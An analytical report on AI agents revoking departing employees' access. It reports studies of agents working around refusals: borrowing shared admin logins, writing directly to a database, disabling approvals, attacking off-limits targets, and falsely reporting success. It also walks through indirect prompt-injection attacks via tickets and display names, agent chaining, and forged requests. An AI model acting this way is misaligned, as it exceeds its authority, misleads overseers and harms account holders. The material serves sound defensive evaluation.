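The cost of long tasks has also fallen. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed one in five, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and completed 13.0%, so each completed task cost roughly $195. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per task for its agent, or about $56 per completed task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person.

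A single removal should cost far less than any of these because it is much shorter. The number of steps needed to remove Dana's access is closer to the original OSWorld, where agents took about 30 steps per task, than to its successor, where Claude Opus 4.7 took 318. Agents also complete fewer of the longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each had a binary score of 20–24% on workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

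Short tasks aren't always easy for agents. The researchers called a workflow easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Of the workflows that a person could finish in half an hour, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. The models did worst when they had to work out something the instructions didn't state, keep track of many items, or choose between conflicting records. Finding the right Dana among four accounts takes only a few clicks, but it involves some of the same difficulties.

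OpenAI also reports results on AutomationBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. OpenAI lists this test under professional work rather than computer use and does not describe its tasks, so the scores aren't good evidence of how well agents work on administration pages.

### Why partial credit can mislead

The two scores can rank agents differently. Simular's agent had a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3, but Muse Spark finished more workflows. If a person will finish the work, as with a draft report, the partial score may be the better guide because it reflects how much work remains.

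Access removal is different because one missed step can defeat the purpose of the rest. Suppose an agent completes six of the seven steps in Dana's removal but doesn't sign Dana out of all devices. If the steps had equal weight, the agent would get a partial score of 86%, but Dana could keep reading supplier contracts until the session expired. If the agent deactivated the other Dana instead, it could still get credit for cancelling an export and transferring some contracts.

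A strict binary score has the opposite fault. It treats failing to transfer one contract the same as failing to disable the account, although the company can transfer the contract later without much harm. The most useful measure would be binary but require only that the leaver can no longer get in and that nobody else's access has changed. A company could count leftover paperwork separately.

More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap between partial and binary scores. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* tests, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its binary score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of about one task. The model got further into the workflows but didn't finish more of them.

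The researchers found that agents often submitted work without checking the properties that mattered, and sometimes failed to correct errors they had already noticed. Every model they analysed devoted less than 7% of its effort to recovering from and repairing mistakes. A harness that requires a read-back check would force an agent to do some of the checking it might otherwise skip.

### Errors in the tests

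In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures. Two AI models examined the actions and screenshots from every attempt. Two groups of people, working separately, then reviewed all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the automatic check rejected the result. One check, for example, rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. In the other seven, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

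The two human groups agreed in their judgments on only 86% of the attempts they reviewed, a set the researchers had chosen to include the hardest cases. With 150 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

These errors make published scores slightly too low. Among the OSWorld failures in the sample, 14% were really successes. If the same share applied to Claude Fable 5, correcting the errors would raise its score from 86% to about 88%. The share is probably higher for such a strong model, because broken tasks and faulty checks remain when genuine failures become rare. Agents may therefore miss the last few points on an old test more because of flaws in the test than because of their own mistakes.

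WorkArena had no wrong verdicts among 24 failures, though with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. Its method suits account work because it checks the relevant records and fields in ServiceNow instead of matching the wording of an answer. A company could test an agent the same way, by having a program or a person compare the account's status before and after the task.

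For access removal, wrongly counting a failed attempt as a success matters more than wrongly counting a success as a failure. Dong and colleagues reviewed only attempts scored as failures, so they did not estimate how often failed attempts are counted as successes.

They also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. In the largest group, 30% of the failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. In one ServiceNow task, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed no results. Clicking in the wrong place, losing track of information and misusing tools together accounted for only 14%.

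Failures of this kind are annoying but fairly safe in access work. An agent that clicks the same button 27 times will reach its step limit, and somebody will find out that the account is still active. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could detect the problem by looking for repeated actions and unchanged screens. They haven't tested such a program, which would have to allow for pages that load slowly.

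### False reports of success

A failure is more dangerous when the agent reports it as a success. In the study by Dong and colleagues, eight agents stopped too early and four missed or misjudged a check of their work, together making up 10% of the genuine failures. This is not the rate of false reports, because some agents that stopped early may have admitted that the task was incomplete, while others may have finished the wrong task and reported success.

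In one Salesforce run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to add a type of record called "Case" to a list, but it clicked beside the "Add" button and nothing happened. The harness recorded the click in the agent's history. On the next turn, the model treated the step as done and went on to add a user, even though the list on the screen was still empty. Agent-S2.5 also missed the button, but it has a separate step that compares each result with the intended one. It detected the empty list, clicked again and completed the task.

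The effect of false reports depends on two rates. Let *s* be the share of removals that succeed and *c* the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent reports all its real successes correctly, the share of its success reports that are false is

(1 − *s*)*c* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

Two agents with the same success rate could leave very different numbers of former employees with access, depending on how often they report failed removals as successes. At a company that makes 600 removals a year, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails 30 times. If it reports 10% of those failures as successes, three failed removals a year go unnoticed, and about one success report in 190 is false. If it reports half of them as successes, 15 go unnoticed and one success report in 39 is false.

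None of the tests described here measures *c*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to make false statements about its own capabilities. This result is only loosely relevant, because an agent could describe its capabilities accurately and still be wrong about whether a particular click worked. A company should already be comparing the agent's reports with the application's records, and it can use that comparison to estimate *c*.

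### Many removals

An agent with a high success rate on single tasks can still often fail to remove all of a leaver's access. If each removal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing all *n* removals is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a leaver's six disconnected applications, for all 20 applications if the company had no automatic removal, and for the 600 removals in a year with 100 leavers.

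| Success per application | All 6 applications cleared | All 20 applications cleared | Expected failures in 600 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 30 |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 0.6 |

If each removal had a 95% chance of success, about one leaver in four would keep access to at least one of the six disconnected applications. With 20 applications, nearly two in three would keep access to at least one. Even with a 99.9% success rate, the company would have a 45% chance of at least one failure during the year.

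If automatic removal handles 14 of the 20 applications and leaves six to the same agent, the chance of a complete departure rises from 36% to 74%, provided that the automatic removals work. Connecting another application to the identity provider may therefore help more than waiting for a better model.

Checking the agent's work helps even more. If a read-back check catches 90% of the agent's failures and a person then corrects them, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time produces correct results 99.5% of the time. The chance of removing access correctly in all six applications rises from 74% to 97%. The gain is smaller if the check tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

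### Why an average isn't enough

The calculation above uses one success rate for every application, but real applications differ in difficulty. One measure that takes this into account is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. For a test with *N* tasks, if the agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ each time, then

pass^*k* = (*p*₁^*k* + *p*₂^*k* + … + *p*_N^*k*) / *N*

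Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, for an average success rate of 90%. If it succeeded 90% of the time on every task, its chance of completing a task eight times in a row would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. Its actual pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% on the easy half and 0.8⁸, or 17%, on the hard half. The agent is more consistent than one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task because its failures are concentrated in half the tasks.

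Failures on ServiceNow also cluster in certain types of task. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the browser agent with Claude Opus 4.6 completed all ten variants for 48% of the task types. Its average success rate was below 83%, so if its failures had been spread evenly, it would have completed all ten for no more than about 16%. This shows that an agent can be dependable on some kinds of work and unreliable on others, though the measure isn't strictly pass^10 because the ten variants aren't identical attempts.

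For a single departure, differences between applications have the opposite effect, lowering the chance of a complete removal. If a leaver has accounts in six disconnected applications, the agent must succeed in every one, so the chance of a complete removal is the product of the six success rates. If three applications always work and three work 80% of the time, that chance is 0.8³, or 51%. If all six work 90% of the time, the average success rate is the same, but the chance is 53%. This difference grows with the gap between easy and hard applications.

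A single problem can also cause failures in several applications at once. If the AI provider has an outage on Friday evening, all six removals fail. If the request contains the wrong employee number, the agent may remove the wrong person's access to all six applications. Over a year, linked failures like these affect fewer leavers than the same number of separate failures, but each affected leaver keeps access to more applications.

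A company should therefore measure each application separately and not rely on an overall average. In the example, if staff took over the three difficult applications, the agent would complete all its remaining work. With a somewhat better model, the same three applications could still be the main source of failures.

### A pilot at IBM

Evidence from companies using agents in daily work would be more useful than any of these tests. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, by Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, describes an IBM pilot that began in mid-2025. IBM runs recruitment for other companies, and the agent answered recruiters' questions, such as which source of candidates to prioritise for a vacancy.

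The agent was still being considered for production, although the paper's subtitle refers to enterprise production. In the pilot, it used 13 read-only APIs. The full system can also operate a browser, but IBM disabled that part to comply with its governance rules. The pilot therefore did not test screen control or changes to records, and an agent needs both to remove an account in a disconnected application.

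The agent answered 87% of 26 test tasks correctly, and 95% of its responses included a log of where the data came from. Shlomov and colleagues estimate that it could cut the time for a typical question from about 20 minutes to between two and five. They describe this and other benefits as preliminary estimates from simulated work, and they did not test the estimates for statistical significance.

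The restrictions on the agent may be the most relevant part of the study for access removal. IBM's agent led published results on two tests at the time, including one for web browsing, but the company still began with read-only access. It planned to allow changes later, once staff trusted the agent. Business users also required explicit control over when the agent needed a person's approval. The team found that general test scores weren't enough to justify adoption, so it built its own test from the recruiters' real questions.

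### Testing an agent before use

A company considering an agent for access removal can run its own tests with dummy accounts in each application, since public tests are too small to establish the success rates it needs. If an agent completes *n* independent removals without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a success rate above 99% therefore takes about 300 removals without a failure, and showing a rate above 99.9% takes about 3,000.

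Real departures are too infrequent to test an agent on 300 removals. An application that loses three users a month would take more than eight years to reach that number, but an agent can work through 300 dummy accounts in a day or two if each takes five minutes. The accounts should include two people with the same name, a suspended user hidden by a filter and an administrator who owns contracts, because 300 easy removals would provide little evidence about how the agent handles difficult ones. The company should repeat the test when it changes the model or the vendor redesigns the page.

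## Wrong accounts, excess changes and exceeded authority

An agent can remove Dana Whitlock's access correctly and still do damage by resetting a colleague's password or turning off a setting the whole company relies on. A test that checks only whether her access was removed would count that run as a success. This damage can occur without an attacker if the agent goes beyond an ordinary request in order to complete it.

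### Four failures in account work

It helps to separate four failures, because different checks catch them.

| Failure | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the wrong person | The agent deactivates the Dana Whitlock in Legal | Match the employee number before acting |
| Doing more than was asked | Dana's rights come from a group called Purchasing. The agent removes the group's rights, and 11 colleagues lose access too | Compare everyone else's access before and after |
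| Pressing on when the task is blocked or contradictory | The agent's login may not deactivate administrators, so it signs in with the shared "admin" password | Stop at the first refusal and ask |
| Obeying a harmful request literally | A manager asks for the deletion of every account unused for 90 days. The agent deletes those of two people on parental leave | Have someone read the list of names first |

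Better matching would prevent the mix-up between the two Danas, but it would not fix the problem with the 90-day request, because every account the agent deletes meets the manager's condition.

A contradictory request can look harmless and still lead an agent to make a change nobody asked for. Suppose the purchasing manager writes, "Deactivate Dana today, but let Dana approve the three waiting contracts on Monday." A careful agent would ask which part matters more, because trying to satisfy both could mean creating a second account for Dana, who would then keep access after leaving.

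### What each error costs

If the agent fails to remove an account, someone can still use it to get into the application, and usually nobody notices. If it removes the wrong account, it locks out someone who still works at the company and will probably call the help desk within hours. Which mistake does more harm depends on how likely someone is to misuse the leftover account and whether the company can undo the wrong removal.

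The following example uses invented figures:

- The company makes 600 removals a year. The agent misses 2% of them and acts on the wrong account in another 0.2%.
- A leftover account has a one in 1,000 chance of misuse, which would cost $200,000. Each missed removal therefore costs $200 on average.
- Deactivating the wrong account costs four hours of a colleague's work and one hour of an administrator's, at $60 an hour, or $300 in all.
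- Deleting the wrong account costs $20,000, because staff have to rebuild the lost records.

If *N* is the number of removals, *m* and *w* are the rates of missed and wrong removals, and *C*ₘ and *C*_w are their costs, the expected cost per year is

*N* × (*m* × *C*ₘ + *w* × *C*_w)

| Agent's action | 12 missed removals | 1.2 wrong removals | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivate | $2,400 | $360 | $2,760 |
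| Delete | $2,400 | $24,000 | $26,400 |

The agent is equally accurate in both rows. If it deactivates accounts, missed removals make up 87% of the cost, so the company should concentrate on finding leftover accounts. If it deletes them, missed removals make up only 9%, and preventing wrong removals matters far more. (Deactivating the wrong Dana also leaves the right one with access. The example ignores this, because the locked-out colleague's complaint would soon reveal it.)

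The same figures show how sure an agent should be before it acts on a doubtful account, such as the one with the private webmail address. Let *p* be the probability that the account belongs to the leaver. Acting costs less on average than leaving the account alone when

*p* > *C*_w / (*C*_w + *C*ₘ)

With these costs, the agent should be at least 60% sure before it deactivates the account and 99% sure before it deletes it.

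The agent can also ask the manager, which usually costs less than guessing to avoid the interruption. If the manager knows the answer and needs five minutes to give it, asking costs $5. Deactivating the account is cheaper only if the agent is more than 98.3% sure that it belongs to the leaver, and leaving it alone is cheaper only if the agent puts that probability below 2.5%.

After a hostile dismissal, if the chance of misuse is one in 20, a missed removal costs $10,000 on average, and the confidence needed to deactivate an account falls from 60% to about 3%. When nobody can answer the agent until Monday, the company may therefore want to let it block any account that could plausibly be the leaver's and restore it later if the guess was wrong. This permission should never include deleting accounts.

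Batch size also affects the risk. Suppose the agent works from 12 lists of 50 names instead of handling 600 separate removals, and each list has a 0.2% chance of being entirely wrong, perhaps because the agent read the column of current staff instead of the column of leavers. The expected number of wrong removals is still 1.2 a year. But the company has about a 70% chance of at least one wrong removal during the year if the agent handles removals separately, and a 2.4% chance of 50 or more if it works from lists.

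Fifty lockouts cost more when they happen at once than when they are spread over time. If one administrator restores one account an hour, the first colleague loses four working hours and the last loses 53. The total cost is $88,500, compared with $15,000 if the lockouts are spread out. Restoring the whole list with one command would avoid most of the difference, so the company should test that command before it lets the agent work in batches.

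### Finishing the task while breaking something else

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured how often an agent reaches its goal but causes harm in the process. They took 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and built 45 versions with the same instructions but an added hazard. Every version could still be completed safely. A program then checked whether the agent had reached the original goal and whether it had changed anything it should have left alone.

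In one version, which resembles the problem of the two Danas, the user asks for a new email signature, but the mail program now holds two more identities with their own signatures. The agent must change only the intended one. In another version, the user asks for a certain permission on every file under a folder. A safe agent changes the files and leaves the stricter permissions on the subfolders unchanged.

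The agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely (62.2%). In the other 17 (37.8%), it reached the goal but broke at least one safety condition. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something, and best on tasks where it had to preserve existing settings. Because there were only 45 tasks, the true rate of unsafe completions on similar tasks could plausibly be from 25% to 52%.

Some of the safety conditions are debatable. In one task, the user asks the agent to save slides under a name that another file already has. To pass, the agent must keep the old file and choose a different name, though some users would want the old file replaced. For accounts, this strict standard is justified only where the loss would be permanent, as it can be after a deletion.

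The researchers also had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, approve or block each action before the agent took it. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28. The second model turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. In a separate test on 324 individual actions, it judged 79.9% correctly overall but only about half of those from the hazardous tasks. Hazards that mislead an agent apparently also mislead a model reviewing its actions.

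*OSWORLD 2.0* includes eight checks for side effects on some of its tasks. One detects users whom the agent has added to high-risk permission groups, and another detects leaked passwords and keys. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a programming project and publish the code. It read a file containing a secret key, treated the key as an ordinary part of the program and published it. The run received full marks for the task, and only the separate check revealed the leak. A company testing an agent on dummy accounts should likewise check every user's status and role, not only the leaver's.

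### Pressing on after a refusal

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks that a careful person would question. A third of the tasks were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. On these, the models pursued the goal anyway in 87.4% of runs and carried out the undesired action in 28.9%. The second figure is lower partly because nearly half the tasks could not be completed.

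An agent can cause harm by attempting an impossible task. In one test, agents were asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory, on a machine with far too little space. After failing in the settings screens, they turned to powerful disk commands and sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work or current models. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, and the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025 or earlier. Instructing the models to consider safety and reflect before acting reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

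Agents also work around obstacles in tasks that can be completed. Across 216 runs of *OSWORLD 2.0* by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in a third of the tasks and read hidden application data in 14%. In the travel-booking task with the moving pop-up, GPT-5.5 searched the site's code for internal commands and used the browser's signed-in session to open the checkout page directly. In another task, it forced an office program to close five times, then discarded the recovery data without asking.

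An API is often the better way to manage an account, but an agent that improvises with internal commands may miss warnings and confirmations that the visible pages would show. In the contracts application, it might never see a message that Dana is the last working administrator.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that starts just after the agent meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outside controls that might have stopped the agent. But 19% is still too high for an agent that can also reach a shared administrator password.

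OpenAI also ran a test that put an off-limits target beside extremely hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved. That incident arose from hacking exercises, not account management.

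Astra has exceeded its limits in other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A removal request should therefore state which accounts and logins the agent must not use, even if the limits seem obvious.

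The example closest to account management also comes from a simulation, in which OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff and a model generated the replies from other software. In one replay, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The application rejected the normal request, so Astra used an administrative connection to create the memberships directly in the database, without asking. In another, Astra set up an hourly assistant, gave it more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions.

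### Harmful requests from an authorised user

An agent that does exactly what its user asks can still cause harm, so it should refuse malicious requests and ask about careless ones. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers both deliberate misuse and misbehaviour that nobody requested.

Many requests become harmful only in context. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. On 30 such tasks, the nine models carried out the harmful action in 52.5% of runs on average. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports that tasks with harmless-looking instructions led to harmful outcomes in more than 90% of cases, even for models trained to be safe.

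A legitimate removal and an abusive one can look identical on the screen. A manager who demands that the agent lock someone out immediately may be handling a dismissal or trying to silence an employee who has just complained. The agent usually can't tell which from the application, so it needs confirmation from someone other than the manager, such as the personnel department.

### How newer models compare

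In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal benchmark of computer-use safety. The rate of bad outcomes was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models ran in the same simple harness, without the confirmation rules and automatic review that OpenAI's users normally get.

OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates, including Astra's 2.4%, don't show how often a model would misbehave in a company's daily use. The ranking is more informative, but it may favour Astra because OpenAI wrote the test around its own idea of good behaviour and trains its models to take care with consequential actions. Claude Fable's rate fell from 18.3% to 9.5% between two versions, which suggests that the improvement isn't limited to one developer.

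The system card breaks down the results of related tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. The tests included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, which an agent would also face on an administration page. Each task had a safe solution.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
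| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Some rows show rates above the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only on the tasks where that outcome was possible. The outcomes in the last two rows matter most for access removal because they would include deleting the wrong data or giving someone excessive rights. Astra's zeros are encouraging, but the test could have missed rare failures.

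The replayed coding tasks better reflect ordinary work, because OpenAI did not select them to cause trouble. Among 54,218 tasks, a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 (about one in 1,600) and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (about one in 740). But these were coding tasks, and each model produced only the last turn. In 9.6% of cases, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded such cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

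### Comparing agents with human administrators

Human administrators make the same four mistakes. They confuse people with similar names, remove whole groups, borrow a colleague's login to get around a refusal and follow foolish instructions because they came from a manager. An agent with a 1% error rate would be an improvement if the people it replaced had a rate of 3%. The studies above compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether agents make fewer mistakes than human administrators.

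A fair comparison would assign the same removal requests at random to agents and to the administrators who normally handle them, giving both the same permissions and written procedure. Someone who didn't know which group had done the work would compare every account before and after the work. The comparison should count missed removals, wrong removals and lost data separately, because an agent could make fewer mistakes in total but more of the serious ones.

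Such a trial needs many removals to compare rates of rare errors. Each group would need about 4,700 for the trial to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a wrong-removal rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual significance level. At five minutes per removal, one group's removals would take one administrator almost ten weeks.

Including more difficult cases reduces the number of removals the test needs. If the dummy accounts include enough namesakes, shared groups and contradictory requests to raise the error rates to 20% and 10%, about 200 removals per group would be enough. The company would then have to estimate from its own records how often such cases arise, because an agent might do better on hard removals but worse on the routine ones that make up most of the work.

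Even if agents and administrators had equal error rates, the risks would differ, because ten copies of one model might misread the same page in the same way on the same afternoon, which ten administrators are unlikely to do. The trial should therefore also record how often several runs fail on the same case.

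## Hostile instructions in tickets, names and web pages

Someone who can't sign in to the contracts application can still open a support ticket or choose a display name that the agent administering the application will later read. If that text contains instructions and the agent follows them, the person has used the agent's administrator rights without stealing a password. This attack is called prompt injection, and security researchers call it indirect when the agent encounters the text in the material it works with rather than receiving it from its user. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists tickets, documents, web pages and tool results as places where such instructions can appear.

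### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, including the harness's standing rules, the user's request, and the application's pages and screenshots. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than text from a page. These measures make the model more likely to obey the right person, but nothing inside the model checks who wrote a sentence before that sentence affects the next action.

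The formula for the agent's choice can show what an attacker controls. If *x* is the text an outsider wrote and *u*ₜ is the rest of the screen, then

*a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *g*, *m*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *x*)

The attacker can try different versions of *x* until one makes a harmful action likely, but can't change the goal *g*. If the agent copies *x* into its notes, the text also enters the memory *m*ₜ and can affect actions long after the page has closed.

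Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a program treats text typed into a form as part of a command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never runs the text. Ordinary language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

The agent needs some of the instructions on a page, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. For example, it would get stuck if it ignored "Choose a new owner before deactivating this user." It has to judge which instructions belong to its task, and an attacker will try to write instructions that appear to belong.

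### Who writes an administration page

Much of the text on an application's administration pages is written by people who aren't administrators, so it may not be trustworthy even though only administrators can open the pages.

| Text | Who can write it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name, job title and profile | The account's holder | To find the right account |
| Name on a sign-up form | Sometimes anyone | To review new or unused accounts |
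| Support ticket | Staff, customers or, if the queue accepts email, anyone | To learn what to do |
| Reason for an access request | The person who wants access | To decide or summarise |
| Title of a contract or export | Colleagues and sometimes suppliers | To transfer ownership |
| Help page or forum post | The vendor or the public | To learn how a feature works |

A departing employee has more opportunities than most outsiders to plant instructions where the agent may read them. Dana Whitlock chose the names on two accounts, titled 41 contracts and may have opened dozens of tickets. The agent may read all of this text while removing Dana's access.

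Reco, which sells security software, tested this kind of attack on a sales agent that used Claude Fable 5 in Salesforce. Reco planted a false internal note in a customer record, instructing the agent to look up deals with an unrelated company. When the user asked for a draft of a follow-up message, the agent looked up those deals, even though its standing instructions were to treat record fields as data and never follow instructions in them. A single example from a company with a product to sell can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a written rule doesn't reliably prevent it.

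### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared commercial computer. A compiler, a program that turns source code into software, had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. A customer without access to that folder told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

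An agent with an administrator's login is in the same position as the compiler. When it tries to deactivate a user, the application checks whether the agent's account has permission, but can't determine whether the instruction came from the manager's request or from a sentence in a ticket. Either way, the application's log will show a change made by an authorized account.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a way to attack ServiceNow's own AI agents. A user with few rights could write instructions into a field of a record. When a colleague with greater rights later asked an agent to work on that record, the agent could follow the instructions and call on more powerful agents. By default, the agents ran with the colleague's rights, not those of the person who wrote the instructions. AppOmni found that an attacker could copy data, change records and raise privileges this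 way. It traced the problem to default settings that let agents find and call on one another, so customers could reduce the risk by changing those settings, without waiting for a better model.

Injection can also work when no one has asked for help with the hostile record. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data with no action by the user. EchoLeak exposed information but did not give the attacker control of accounts.

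### An attack through one ticket

Suppose Dana expects to be dismissed and wants to keep reading supplier contracts.

1. A week before leaving, Dana opens a ticket about a slow report. Further down, Dana adds a paragraph that resembles a note from the IT department about how to handle certain accounts.
2. On Friday the agent receives the removal request. It opens Dana's tickets because it has to pass unfinished work to Helen Marsh.
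3. The paragraph joins the request in the model's history. If the model takes it for company policy, it changes its plan.
4. The agent makes the change Dana wanted, or leaves out a step, and the application has no reason to object.
5. The agent reports that the removal is complete, perhaps listing the exception as routine.

The paragraph could aim at any of three results, and different checks would reveal them.

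| Aim | What the agent does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access | Leaves the private webmail account active | Comparing the result with the original request |
| Restore access | Reactivates an account after the removal | Checking the account again the next day |
| Grant access | Gives another account administrator rights | Comparing everyone's roles before and after |

Keeping access may be the easiest goal for an attacker, since the agent only has to skip a step and the log contains no suspicious entry. A read-back check would catch the omission if the checker works from the manager's request. If the checker also reads Dana's tickets, the same paragraph could mislead it too. A company should give the checker the request and the account records, and nothing else that Dana wrote.

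### Forged requests

An attacker may not need to hide any instructions. Suppose an attacker submits a ticket in the purchasing manager's name, falsely reporting that Helen Marsh left at noon and asking for her account to be closed. The agent handles requests like this every day. A filter that looks for text meant to divert the agent from its task will find none, because closing Helen's account is the task.

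Someone might send such a notice to harass a colleague, or to lock out the person most likely to notice a theft. A false notice that Dana has returned as a contractor would be more valuable to an attacker, because it could persuade an agent to reactivate both accounts. To catch either lie, somebody has to check the request against a source the sender can't edit, such as the personnel system, or call the manager on a known number.

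A model that resists prompt injection better isn't necessarily better at judging forged requests. Fable 5.1 had the best result of any Anthropic model on an outside test of prompt injection. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

Human help desks have the same weakness. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023. In a 2025 lawsuit, it alleged that the attacker had phoned its help desk, which Cognizant ran, and posed as an employee. According to Clorox, the help desk gave out new passwords and reset the extra sign-in checks without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and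 not for security.

If Clorox's account is right, the desk failed at a check that software could enforce. A harness can block any removal request that has no matching entry in the personnel system, however urgent or friendly the sender sounds, while a person may skip the check to be helpful. But a person might recognise that the voice isn't the purchasing manager's. An attacker can also practise in private for weeks against an agent built on a public model, which isn't possible with an exact copy of the person who answers the phone.

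### Attack rates for screen agents

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated 9 November 2026, but the detailed figures here are for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and three other Claude models. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model controlled a screen, or 2,800 per model. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect incoming material and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

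| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

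Only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and the probes made no difference to that rate. Reasoning mattered much more. With reasoning off, 3.57% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, about 20 times as many as with it on, so a company that disables it to save money may be losing its best protection.

The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation than the number of attempts. Shade breached two of the 14, so the true share of similar scenarios it could breach might be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Anthropic thinks the test favors the attacker, because Shade trained on the test cases, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how a company has set up its agent.

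A separate test of browser agents used 110 environments with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.09% against Opus 5. No attack succeeded against either model after Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's dangerous actions. But people had developed these attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what attackers could do after studying auto mode.

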